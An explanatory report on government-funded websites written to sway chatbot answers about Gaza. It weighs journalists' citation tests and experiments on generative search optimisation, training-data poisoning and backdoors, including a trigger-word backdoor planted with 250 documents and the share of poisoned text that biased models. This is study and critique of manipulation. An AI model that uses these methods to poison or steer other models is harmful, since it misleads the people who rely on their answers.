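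Not everything on the site supports the Israeli government. Netanyahu has blamed antisemitic incidents on foreign funding of universities, but Responsible Statecraft points to a report on the site that calls the evidence for this "weak and full of exceptions". Such reports may reflect honest research, but they also make the site more credible when it defends Israel on other subjects.

In September 2026 the news outlet Zeteo reported on another site, IsraelFact.com. Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, counted at least 119 articles in a month, about four a day, and found that the headlines were again questions. Some are much narrower than Hanover's, such as "Can Uncultivated Palestinian Farmland Be Expropriated?" The disclaimer, "Israel pays for this site," is also plainer than the legal notice in Hanover's footer, but a chatbot's answer may still leave it out.

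### What controlled experiments found

Alice Lee, an analyst at the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, which the Hanover articles have. Her view, like Market Brew's recipe, largely matches the first academic study of GEO, but later experiments have made it much less clear what the models favour.

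Aggarwal, Murahari, Rajpurohit and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO*, released in 2023 and presented at a conference in 2024. They assembled 10,000 queries and built a simple AI search engine that gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways and observed how its place in the answer changed.

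The main measure of visibility was the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited the page, with extra weight for sentences near the beginning. Since five pages competed for each answer, a typical page started with a share of about 19%. Adding quotations raised this to about 27%, a relative gain of roughly 40%. Adding statistics or citing sources raised it by around 30%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, made a page slightly less visible.

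These results support the campaign's emphasis on sources and figures, but they don't test Stouffer's claim about eligibility, because every page in the experiment was already among the five that the model received. The study shows how a page can get more space in an answer once the system has retrieved it, but not how an unknown website gets retrieved. The researchers also tried their methods on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, and found gains of up to 37%, but they uploaded the pages as files, which again bypassed the search.

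*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri, Green and colleagues, 2025) later tested such rewriting methods on question answering and product recommendations, and found much less benefit. Most had little effect, and many made a page less prominent. Moving a page higher in the list of sources that the model received worked much better. This suggests that ordinary search ranking may matter more for the Hanover site than the style of the reports. A new site with few links from other sites would normally rank poorly in search.

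The value of a neutral, scholarly style is also doubtful. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models pairs of real web pages that supported opposite answers to a contested question, and recorded which answer each model adopted. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value. If that still holds, Hanover's question headings may help it more than its bibliographies do. The experiment also shows the limits of Stouffer's distinction, since making a page more relevant affected which side a model took as well as whether it used the page.

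The think-tank format might also give the pages an advantage in AI search. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with Google and found that AI search strongly favoured independent publications over companies' own websites. The study covered commercial searches, so the result may not apply to war and diplomacy. But if chatbots treat governments' websites as they treat companies', a page from the "Hanover Institute" would have an advantage over the same page on the Israeli Foreign Ministry's site.

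All these experiments used older models than today's chatbots use, and current systems often run several searches before they answer. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a Hanover report would gain in late 2026.

The gains also shrink when competitors copy the method. In the original study, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. When every page cited more sources, Google's fifth-ranked page became 115% more visible, while the top-ranked page lost about 30% of its visibility on average. Puerto and colleagues also found that the total benefit fell as more publishers adopted the methods. This is partly because an answer has limited space, so one page can gain share only if others lose it.

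On the main questions about Gaza, the Israeli-funded sites already face this kind of competition. UN agencies, human rights groups and large news organisations publish pages full of figures and sources without needing a GEO consultant, and search engines usually rank them well. A question about uncultivated farmland is probably closer to a data void, and an Israeli-funded page could keep its advantage until another site answers it directly.

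## Journalists' tests of whether chatbots cited the sites

Between March and August 2026, seven news outlets published tests of whether chatbots would cite the Israeli-funded sites. The Washington Examiner and Axios tried first and got no citations. On 28 July the US news site Drop Site reported the first ones, in an article by Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute. In August, Politico, The Jerusalem Post and The Guardian all found chatbots linking to the Hanover site, but the tests in Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) did not. (The IDF is Israel's army.)

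| Published (2026) | Tester | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Washington Examiner | Wording not given | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cited no Parscale site |
| 25 April | Axios | One search about Israel and Hamas, using language from a Parscale site | ChatGPT cited no Parscale site |
| 28 July | Drop Site | "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" | Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source; Copilot also cited Parscale sites |
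| 28 July | Drop Site | The benefits of technological cooperation between the US and Israel | Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used Parscale sites as sources |
| 28 July | Drop Site | The latest news from Paxpoint.org | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini disclosed the Israeli link; Perplexity and Copilot did not |
| 14 August | Politico | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the Hanover site |
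| By 21 August | The Jerusalem Post | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Perplexity relied heavily on the Hanover site |
| 21 August | Novara Media | Questions similar to Politico's | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not use the Hanover site |
| 26 August | The Guardian | New research published by the Hanover Institute | ChatGPT linked to four Hanover reports, with a warning |

Axios describes a single search. Accounts of the other tests do not give the number of queries, so they provide examples but not citation rates.

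The tests of the Parscale sites contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Perplexity and Copilot cited the sites in Drop Site's test, but the Examiner and Axios had not tried those chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude did not cite a Parscale site in answer to a general question in any of these tests. Only Gemini's results differed between tests. It cited nothing from the network in March, but it used Parscale sites to answer Drop Site's question about technology, according to NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), a summary of the evidence by an Arab news site.

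Drop Site's question about military cooperation produced the best-known result. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) repeated it two days later, and in August Responsible Statecraft wrote that chatbots "frequently cite" the Parscale sites. Neither article reports a new test. The Quincy Institute publishes Responsible Statecraft and employs Cleveland-Stout, so the broad claim and its evidence come from the same organisation. The examples show three chatbots have cited the sites, but two questions are too few to establish how often this happens.

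Accounts differ on who ran the tests that Politico reported. Novara Media attributes them to Piro, the firm behind the Hanover site, which would mean that a contractor produced the evidence of its own success. Calcalist and NoonPost say Politico ran them, while Politis says only that Politico cited them. Politico is more likely to have run them than Piro. Piro's filings do not mention language models, and its co-founder told Politico only that the firm was putting facts on the public record. He had little reason to give a reporter proof that chatbots were using the site.

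ChatGPT and Perplexity must have found Hanover's reports through web search, because no developer could have trained a model on them and released it before Politico's article came out on 14 August. Hanover published nearly all the reports from 6 August onwards, and even the one dated 26 June was only seven weeks old when the article appeared. New sites usually rank poorly in search, but on some questions this one appeared in chatbots' answers within days.

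### Whether the chatbots disclosed the funding

Drop Site tested whether chatbot users learn about the funding disclosed in the label at the foot of the Parscale sites. It asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint.org. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

The test was fair in that it asked for news and not for the site's owner, so a chatbot that mentioned Israel did so unprompted. But the question also named the site, which makes disclosure much easier. A chatbot that looks up Paxpoint by name will probably retrieve its home page, including the footer, along with any press coverage of who runs it. It may never retrieve the footer when answering a question about military aid. The only evidence for this more common situation is Responsible Statecraft's statement that chatbots cite the sites without flagging them, which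 gives no count.

The test also does not show that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are more reliable than the other two. NoonPost writes that disclosure varied from one session to another. If all five chatbots disclosed the link 60% of the time, asking each of them once would most likely produce three disclosures and two omissions, which is what Drop Site found.

In the Guardian's test a month later, ChatGPT linked to four Hanover reports but warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists" and linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting. The warning seems to have come from news coverage rather than the label in Hanover's footer. No such coverage existed before Politico's article on 14 August, so a user who asked the same question on 10 August would have had to learn about the funding from the footer.

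Cleveland-Stout also asked Perplexity about Hanover's label. The answer, he told The Guardian, was that users could visit the website and judge its trustworthiness for themselves. This is weak evidence of Perplexity's policy, since a chatbot generates explanations of its own behaviour in the same way as any other text, but it accurately describes what users must do when the label is missing.

### Why the results conflict

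Whether a chatbot cites a site depends largely on how closely the question matches one of the site's pages. The Jerusalem Post asked Perplexity "Is the IDF the most moral army?", and Hanover has a report called "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" Drop Site's question about whether it is "beneficial" to "enhance" military cooperation is close to Allyvia's theme, which is how the alliance benefits Americans. Somebody who asked whether the US should keep arming Israel would probably get more news reports and pages by critics. This doesn't make the tests invalid, because Hanover wrote its headlines to resemble real questions and some people will type something similar. But a result for a question that nearly repeats a headline is weak evidence of what chatbots cite when the question is worded differently.

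However, a close match in wording doesn't always produce a citation. Axios used wording from one of the sites in its test and got none. Governments and large news organisations constantly publish about Israel and Hamas, the subject of the test, so the Parscale page had strong competition.

The Guardian asked ChatGPT for new research from the Hanover Institute by name, so ChatGPT could hardly answer without linking to the Hanover site. The test showed how ChatGPT described the institute, but not whether it would have chosen Hanover over other sources on Gaza.

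Chatbots also use different search services. NoonPost, drawing on the companies' documentation, explains that Copilot sends its queries to Microsoft's Bing and Gemini uses Google Search, while ChatGPT sends queries to search providers and may run further searches after receiving the first results. Anthropic told the Examiner that Claude's results can vary because it relies on third-party infrastructure. A page that ranks well on Bing but badly on Google could appear in Copilot's answers and not in Gemini's.

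Chatbots that find the same page may treat it differently. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, published by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-optimisation tools, describes planting a fake investigation of a brand on the blogging platform Medium. Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Grok (from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) all relied more on the fake investigation than on the brand's official answers. Another chatbot never repeated false details, but it never used the brand's own website either. A campaign could therefore succeed on several chatbots and fail completely on another.

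The tester's location may also affect a chatbot's answers. Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in chatbots' answers, sent ChatGPT identical prompts about Israel's conduct from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. According to Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, the answers were broadly similar, but those received in Israel emphasised self-defence and the fight against terrorism more. Novara Media is British and The Jerusalem Post is Israeli, so they may have received different search results for the same question, and their findings could both be correct.

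Drop Site also ran its tests four months later than the Examiner, so the Parscale sites had had more time to publish and to enter search indexes. The Hanover site had little time to do this before Politico exposed it, eight days after its main burst of publishing began. Novara got its negative result a week after that. By then, news articles about Hanover were competing with Hanover's own pages, and AI companies had had a chance to demote the site. Companies do sometimes act on particular failures. When the US public broadcaster NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong in a test of foreign propaganda, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

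Press exposés can also make a site easier to find. Novara's article links directly to four Hanover reports, and such links can raise the reports' search rankings. The same coverage can lead chatbots to warn users about the site.

Chance accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. A chatbot can run different searches each time it is asked the same question, and it can choose different passages from the results. If Perplexity cited Hanover in 30% of its answers on these subjects, a tester who asked five questions would see no citation about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). One newsroom could easily find heavy use of the site while another, testing the same chatbot in the same week, found none.

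### What a few tries can show

The same arithmetic gives a limit on what a failed test can rule out. Suppose a chatbot cites the sites in a share *p* of its answers, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of getting no citation in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

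The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The shortcut is close enough for about 20 or more tries, but very small tests require the full formula.

| Tries without a citation | Highest citation rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Axios's single search is therefore compatible with almost any citation rate. The Examiner's result is probably stronger, since its reporters seem to have tried several prompts to get a citation. But if they tried each chatbot ten times, the true rate for any one chatbot could still have been as high as 26%.

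Even 100 tests in which a chatbot never cited the sites would not rule out a citation rate of 3%. If people asked the chatbot 100,000 questions about Israel in a day, it would cite the sites in 3,000 answers at that rate.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which repeats of the same question are not. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions five times each and gets no citations. If each question either always brings up a site or never does, the repeats add nothing, so the tester has only 20 useful tries and the upper bound is 14% instead of 3%. The questions also have to be a fair sample of what people ask. A hundred questions about Hamas that produced no citations would be very weak evidence about questions on trade with Israel.

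One citation proves that a chatbot can retrieve the site and present it as a source, even if many other attempts fail. Estimating how often this happens requires the tester to report every attempt, including the failures. If a chatbot cites a site in only 1% of its answers, a tester who asks 100 different questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one citation. Journalists have good reason to publish the striking answer and leave out the dull ones, so their examples may come from a much longer series of attempts.

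### Citation, repetition and slant

The tests also differ in what they treat as success. The campaign could affect an answer in at least three ways:

- **Citation:** the answer links to one of the sites.
- **Repetition:** the answer includes a claim or figure that came from the site.
- **Slant:** the answer as a whole is more favourable to Israel than it would have been without the site.

Nearly all the published evidence is about whether chatbots cited the sites. Perplexity's "Yes" on military cooperation might also be evidence of slant, since it agreed with the top source, Allyvia, but Perplexity might have given the same answer without that site. The question invites agreement, and American officials and think tanks have argued for close military ties with Israel for decades. To find out, Drop Site would have had to ask the same question repeatedly with Allyvia excluded from the search.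 NoonPost makes the same point about all the tests, and Politis notes that Politico's citations do not show that the campaign had changed the chatbots' overall output.

A chatbot can cite a sponsored site without helping the sponsor. Responsible Statecraft reports that Hanover's article on the "most moral army" cites a 2022 poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews agreed with that description. A chatbot relying on the article could tell users that fewer than half of Israeli Jews believe the claim. In The Guardian's test, ChatGPT's links to Hanover came with a warning that probably made the reports less persuasive.

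Links also don't reliably show where a claim came from. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages. A chatbot may also repeat Hanover's framing but link only to a newspaper.

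In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that studies online disinformation, distinguishes between citing a site and repeating its claims. GDI says a chatbot can reasonably cite a site run by a hostile state if it identifies the source and puts the claims in context. The greater risk, in its view, is an answer that repeats the claims without context. By that standard, Drop Site's label test is at least as important as its citation tests.

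### An audit that would measure all three

For a test by NPR, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Researchers from the two organisations wrote two questions about each story, one neutral (did this happen?) and one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots by hand. NPR then assessed the answers, checked the cited links against databases of state-controlled media, and ran the same questions through four search engines.

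An audit of the Israeli-funded sites could keep most of this design, but it would need more repetition and one more chatbot, Perplexity, which accounts for many of the known citations of the Parscale and Hanover sites. NPR tested only ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI. A reasonable audit would ask 100 questions five times each, using a new session each time, for 500 answers per chatbot and 3,500 across the seven. The auditor should send the questions from one country over several weeks and record whether the chatbot searched the web for each answer.

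People who have not read the sites should write most of an audit's questions, and no question should name a site. Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and did not represent normal use, and that objection would be stronger against an audit that copied Hanover's headlines. A separate group of questions could deliberately match the headlines to estimate the highest rate at which chatbots are likely to cite the sites.

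Citation is the easiest outcome to measure. The auditor compares every link in the chatbot's answers with a list of the eleven Parscale sites, the Hanover site and IsraelFact.com, the newer site that Thakker reported on. If 25 of 500 answers cite at least one of these sites, the rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points if the answers are independent and more if they are not. The auditor then compares this rate with the search-engine results. If the same pages appear just as often on the first page of Google, the chatbot may not be increasing people's exposure to them.

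Testing whether chatbots repeat the sites' claims requires a list of claims distinctive enough to trace. The Hanover Institute's statement that no court has entered a verdict on war crimes is a poor choice on its own, because it is true and any lawyer might write it. Hanover's finding that 19 of 36 popular explainer videos stated a contested claim as fact is much better, because Hanover produced the figure itself, and an answer that contains it must have taken it from the site or from someone writing about the site. Testers who cannot see the links should check the answers for these claims and note whether the answers attribute them to an Israeli-funded source.

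NPR scored each answer on whether it challenged a false story at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. That works for an invented event, but much of Hanover's material is accurate, though selective. An answer that mentions the lack of a verdict but omits the UN commission's findings would pass a fact-check, so the auditor would have to score important omissions as well as errors.

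Slant is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing what the chatbot would have said without the sites. The auditor would ask each question with the sites available and again with them blocked, then have people rate the answers without knowing which was which. Some services that AI companies sell to software developers let customers exclude specific websites from a search, but these services can behave differently from the public chatbots.

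A simple comparison of all 500 answers would probably miss the effect. Suppose raters score answers on a seven-point scale from hostile to favourable, and citing a site moves an answer's score by one point. If only 5% of answers cite a site, the average moves by 0.05 points. If scores ordinarily vary by about one point, the margin of error in comparing 500 answers with 500 others is about 0.12 points, more than twice the effect. The auditor should therefore concentrate on questions where the sites often appear. If a site appears in half the answers to those questions, the average shifts by 0.5 points, and comparing 100 answers with the site and 100 without it would give a margin of about 0.28 points.

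Piro and Res may already have some of the citation data. NoonPost reports that Piro advertises that it selects target questions, publishes pages, counts how often chatbots cite them and revises them. Res, which built the Hanover site, says it raised the share of tracked questions on which chatbots cited a cybersecurity client from 14% to 75% by publishing about 70 pages in six weeks. This is a sales claim based on Res's own measurements. No journalist has been able to publish the Hanover site's citation rates from before and after Politico's article, but Piro and Res have them if they monitored the site in the same way.

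## Whether the sites entered training data, and how much that could matter

Nick Cleveland-Stout, who wrote Drop Site's article, told The Guardian that he worries more about training data than about live search, because users cannot check a claim that comes without a source.

The firmest evidence on this route is a count of archived pages. The Guardian found that seven Parscale sites appeared 294 times in the index of Common Crawl's July 2026 archive. Common Crawl gives the size of that archive as 2.14 billion pages, so the sites' share was:

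294 ÷ 2,140,000,000 ≈ 0.000014%, or about one page in 7.3 million

The Hanover site did not appear at all. Common Crawl finished its July crawl on the 25th, and Hanover began its main burst of publishing on 6 August. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the next crawl ran from 7 to 20 August, and about a third of the pages it saved were at addresses the crawler had never visited. Some Hanover reports may therefore be in the August archive or a later one. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest archive, which holds 2.20 billion pages collected from 6 to 19 November. The Guardian's count stops at July, but anyone can repeat the search on the newer archives.

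The figure of 294 is less precise than it looks because it counts index entries, which can include home pages and menus as well as articles. Common Crawl warns that measuring how much of a website it has saved is far more complicated than people might think. The true total may also be higher, since the Guardian refers to seven sites and the Washington Examiner listed eleven. Even if it were ten times higher, the sites would make up about one page in 700,000.

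The Guardian wrote that Parscale's network had "already made that journey" into the supply of training data. The count is evidence that the network's pages reached the archive, but not that they were used in training.

### From the archive to a trained model

A developer first chooses which archives to use, if any. One public collection of training text, FineWeb, was built by Hugging Face from Common Crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), a study that searched FineWeb for articles by state media, puts its English part alone at more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each of the 294 Parscale entries held 1,000 words, they would total roughly 400,000 tokens, or one token in 38 million in a collection that size. The version Li and colleagues searched ends in mid-2025, a few months before Parscale's firm started publishing, so it cannot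 contain the sites.

General quality filters, such as the labels from IBM's GneissWeb project that Common Crawl now offers, would probably let the sites through. Filters aimed at propaganda are rarer, but *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes one. The model's developers put Russian-language text through extra screening, partly because French officials had exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. They also screened by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects and leaves only the state's view online. Excluding the Parscale sites would be much simpler, since US filings identify them.

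FineWeb's builders removed repeated text within each of Common Crawl's archives but not between them, so the same page can appear in the collection more than once. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave only 58 million. The average article therefore appears about twice. A Parscale page that Common Crawl saved every month from January to July could appear up to seven times in a collection built this way, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text.

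Developers also decide how much weight to give each source. Common Crawl supplied about 80% of the tokens OpenAI collected for GPT-3, the figure Drop Site's article cites, but had a weight of only 60% in training. OpenAI gave extra weight to Wikipedia and to pages that Reddit users had linked to. On average, it used the Wikipedia text more than three times in training, but it used less than half of the Common Crawl text at all. The leading developers no longer publish these weights. If they still favour selected sources over the general web, a page from Allyvia counts for less in training than its share of the text implies.

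Later tuning may then hide a small bias from the training text, at least when users ask the obvious questions.

### Drop Site's finding on Copilot and Gemini

Responsible Statecraft reported a much stronger claim than the Guardian's. It wrote in August that Drop Site had found many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, to be "successfully trained on data from those websites", but it did not explain how Drop Site had tested this.

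Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the investigation, reports that Drop Site asked chatbots questions and looked at the sources they listed. Drop Site also had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, query Common Crawl and count how often Parscale's sites appeared in each monthly archive, then checked a sample of the results by hand. It found that Common Crawl had started saving the sites early in 2026.

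Using an AI model to run the count is reasonable because the query is simple, the index is public, and the Guardian's later figure is consistent with the result. But the count is the same for every chatbot, so it cannot distinguish Copilot and Gemini from the others. The claim about those two must rest on their answers or on another test that neither account describes.

Answers that list Parscale sites as sources are evidence of web retrieval but not of training, because a chatbot can cite pages that weren't in its model's training data. To test for training, a tester has to switch off web search and ask for information that appears only on the sites. Asking the chatbot whether it was trained on Allyvia doesn't help, because its model has no record of which sites it was trained on.

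The difference between Copilot and ChatGPT also suggests that the citations came from search rather than training. Copilot has long run mainly on OpenAI's models, the same family that powers ChatGPT, so if OpenAI had trained its models on the sites, both chatbots should show the effect. In the published tests, Copilot cited Parscale sites in answer to general questions, but ChatGPT did not. Copilot's use of Bing explains this more easily than training does.

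The sites could still have entered training data. Google and Microsoft crawl the web for their own search engines and could have collected the pages without Common Crawl. But Parscale's firm began publishing in October 2025, so a model in use by July 2026 could have learned from the sites only if its developer was still gathering text that winter or spring.

The version of the article on the Quincy Institute's website says that the campaign is working "according to disinformation experts who reviewed" Drop Site's analysis. It concludes that tens of millions of Americans are increasingly likely to receive answers that Parscale has manipulated. Experts can confirm from archive counts and a handful of chatbot answers that chatbots can reach the sites, but this evidence doesn't show how many people's answers changed. The same version concedes that the pages are "a drop in the bucket of Common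 Crawl data", but argues that even this small amount may be enough.

### Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl

There is a better test of memory for other governments' material. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence operations, published *Pravda in the pipeline*. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda.

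DFRLab first counted pages in Common Crawl. It then tested whether a model had memorised any of the material, using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model whose weights Meta has released. A base model has not been tuned as a chatbot and continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original. Because Llama received only that sentence, a long match is strong evidence that the article was in its training data.

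| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible, since most of the pages are newer than the model's training data |
| One RT article from January 2023 on alleged US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies during 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 | No match |
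| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms' news sites | Many pages, but no article text in those DFRLab checked | No match |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release of March 2023, of a kind that Glassbridge sites host | Press releases readable | Almost word for word |

The study shows that a major model can memorize state propaganda from the open web, and that page counts predict this poorly. Reliable Russian News had about 34 times as many archived pages as the Parscale sites had in July, but Llama reproduced none of it. Llama did reproduce, almost intact, a single RT article that had 17 copies. The number of copies of a text may matter more than the size of a site. Both texts that Llama reproduced, the RT article and a press release, had probably been reprinted elsewhere, since RT is a large, widely quoted broadcaster and companies send out press releases for other sites to carry.

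DFRLab infers from the failed test that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a developer will train on it. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta left the Russian pages out, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Meta could have trained Llama on all 10,000 pages, and Llama's output could reflect a phrase or an attitude from them even if it can't reproduce any page.

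A model that can complete an RT article will not necessarily present its claims as true when a user asks about them. Llama's training data may also have included articles debunking the biolabs story, and a chatbot built on Llama might reject it. DFRLab tested whether the model could recall text, not how it would answer questions. Its statement that "LLM training data has already been compromised" is fair if it means that the data contains some propaganda. Its prediction that 40,000 Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers goes well beyond the experiment, which couldn't test Pravda's text.

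The Glassbridge result affects how to interpret the count of 294. The Glassbridge sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run it, so the archive saved the pages without the articles. An index entry for a Parscale site would look the same whether or not the archived page contained the article's text, so researchers would have to open the pages to get an accurate count. Pravda's builders made their pages easy to crawl by giving the crawler a directory of them. Nothing published about the Parscale sites shows whether they are more like the Glassbridge sites or Pravda's.

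### The 250-document experiment

Critics who accept that 294 pages are very few usually cite one experiment. Drop Site's article, according to a forum post quoting the Quincy Institute's version, says that about 250 malicious documents can plant a "backdoor" in a language model of any size. DFRLab cites the same result. The comparison is tempting because 250 is close to 294.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a study of backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into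 the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary writing, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then gibberish.

With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes. The models produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. Surprisingly, size made very little difference. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were enough for both. Those documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

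This is a serious objection to the argument from dilution. Contrary to what many people had assumed, this attack does not require control of a fixed percentage of the training data, so the largest models are not necessarily the safest. "One page in 7.3 million" is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the Parscale sites.

But we can infer very little about Gaza from this experiment. The trigger appeared nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicted the 250 documents. Training data on whether Israel has committed war crimes, by contrast, includes news reports, court documents, UN findings, Israeli government statements and many arguments about the question. A few hundred more pages would be a small part of that material.

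The behaviour was also far simpler than a political slant. The model only had to write nonsense after a rare word, which the team could measure by checking how random the output looked. To slant its answers on a war, a model would have to treat the evidence differently across thousands of questions that users word in their own ways. A backdoor also affects only conversations that contain the trigger, whereas Israel's contractors want to affect ordinary ones. The team left open whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. DFRLab calls models with 13 billion parameters "very large", but the Llama model it tested is about 31 times bigger.

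The experiment may be a closer guide when a website invents a name or a statistic that appears almost nowhere else, because the site's pages may then be nearly all of a model's training data on the subject. A model trained on Hanover's pages and on no news coverage of them might describe the "Hanover Institute" as a research body, because that's how the site describes itself. That would not show that the model's answers about the war also reflected the institute's views.

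### State media as a comparison

Governments have published news for foreign readers for much longer than they have written for chatbots, and in far larger quantities. Li and colleagues matched the web addresses of state media outlets against FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database whose categories range from independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, to outlets under direct state control.

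All state media together made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. That share is thousands of times larger than the Parscale sites' share of the July archive. Qatar, whose main outlet is Al Jazeera, accounts for 3.58 million English pages over the twelve years. Al Jazeera covers Gaza constantly and critically, so a few hundred blog posts meant to shift the balance of English training text on the war would be very few by comparison.

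A campaign's possible effect on training data depends heavily on its language. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, because so little else exists in those languages. A propaganda campaign in a small language could make up a large part of a model's training data in that language. Israel's contractors are writing in English for Americans, so their pages compete with the most other text.

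Less reassuringly, state-controlled outlets rose from 39% of the archive's English state media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year, and the database had just reclassified the US government's broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 grades, the rise is from 33% to 82%. Much of the late rise came after 2024, when independent publishers began blocking crawlers and their pages fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets fell far less. A government that wants chatbots to repeat its case has good reason to let crawlers in. If newspapers keep withdrawing, funded sites could become more prominent in public archives without publishing anything new. Large developers can partly offset this by buying licences from newspapers, but that doesn't help developers who depend on free data.

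Waight and colleagues (2026), whose work Li and colleagues summarise, tested whether Chinese state media in training text affects a model's answers. They found state-coordinated text in multilingual training collections, and when they trained a model further on that text, its answers became more favourable towards the Chinese government. They also found that commercial chatbots answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the training text in each language affects the answers.

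This is the closest evidence to the Israeli case, and it shows that ordinary political text can change a model's answers without any trigger. But the exposure was much heavier than in the Israeli case. Further training on state media gives a model a concentrated set of one-sided text, and the Chinese material in the original training data comes from a state that has controlled its press for decades and censors the alternatives. The differences between languages may also have other causes, since Chinese-language text differs from English text in many ways besides propaganda.

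Li and colleagues tested how retrieved text affects models' answers about territorial disputes. When models read a country's state media before answering, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. The Parscale sites publish this kind of text. The experiment makes influence through search more plausible, but it provides no evidence about influence through training.

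### How much text it takes to change a belief

Researchers have tried in several experiments to change the claims that appear in a model's output. The amount of text required varied, mostly because they tried to change different things.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) included an attack that needed no trigger. The team trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on text containing biased comparisons, for example between two products, and then tuned them as chatbots. The bias survived the tuning when the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data. For Common Crawl's July archive, 0.1% would be about 2.1 million pages, more than 7,000 times the Parscale count.

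A much smaller share was enough to affect a medical model. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false claims about vaccines, which took about 2,000 articles. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The same share of the July archive would be about 21,000 pages, 73 times the Parscale count of 294. But if the number of articles matters rather than their share, as the backdoor study suggests, 2,000 is only about seven times the Parscale count, and a firm publishing at the Hanover site's pace would produce that many in about five months.

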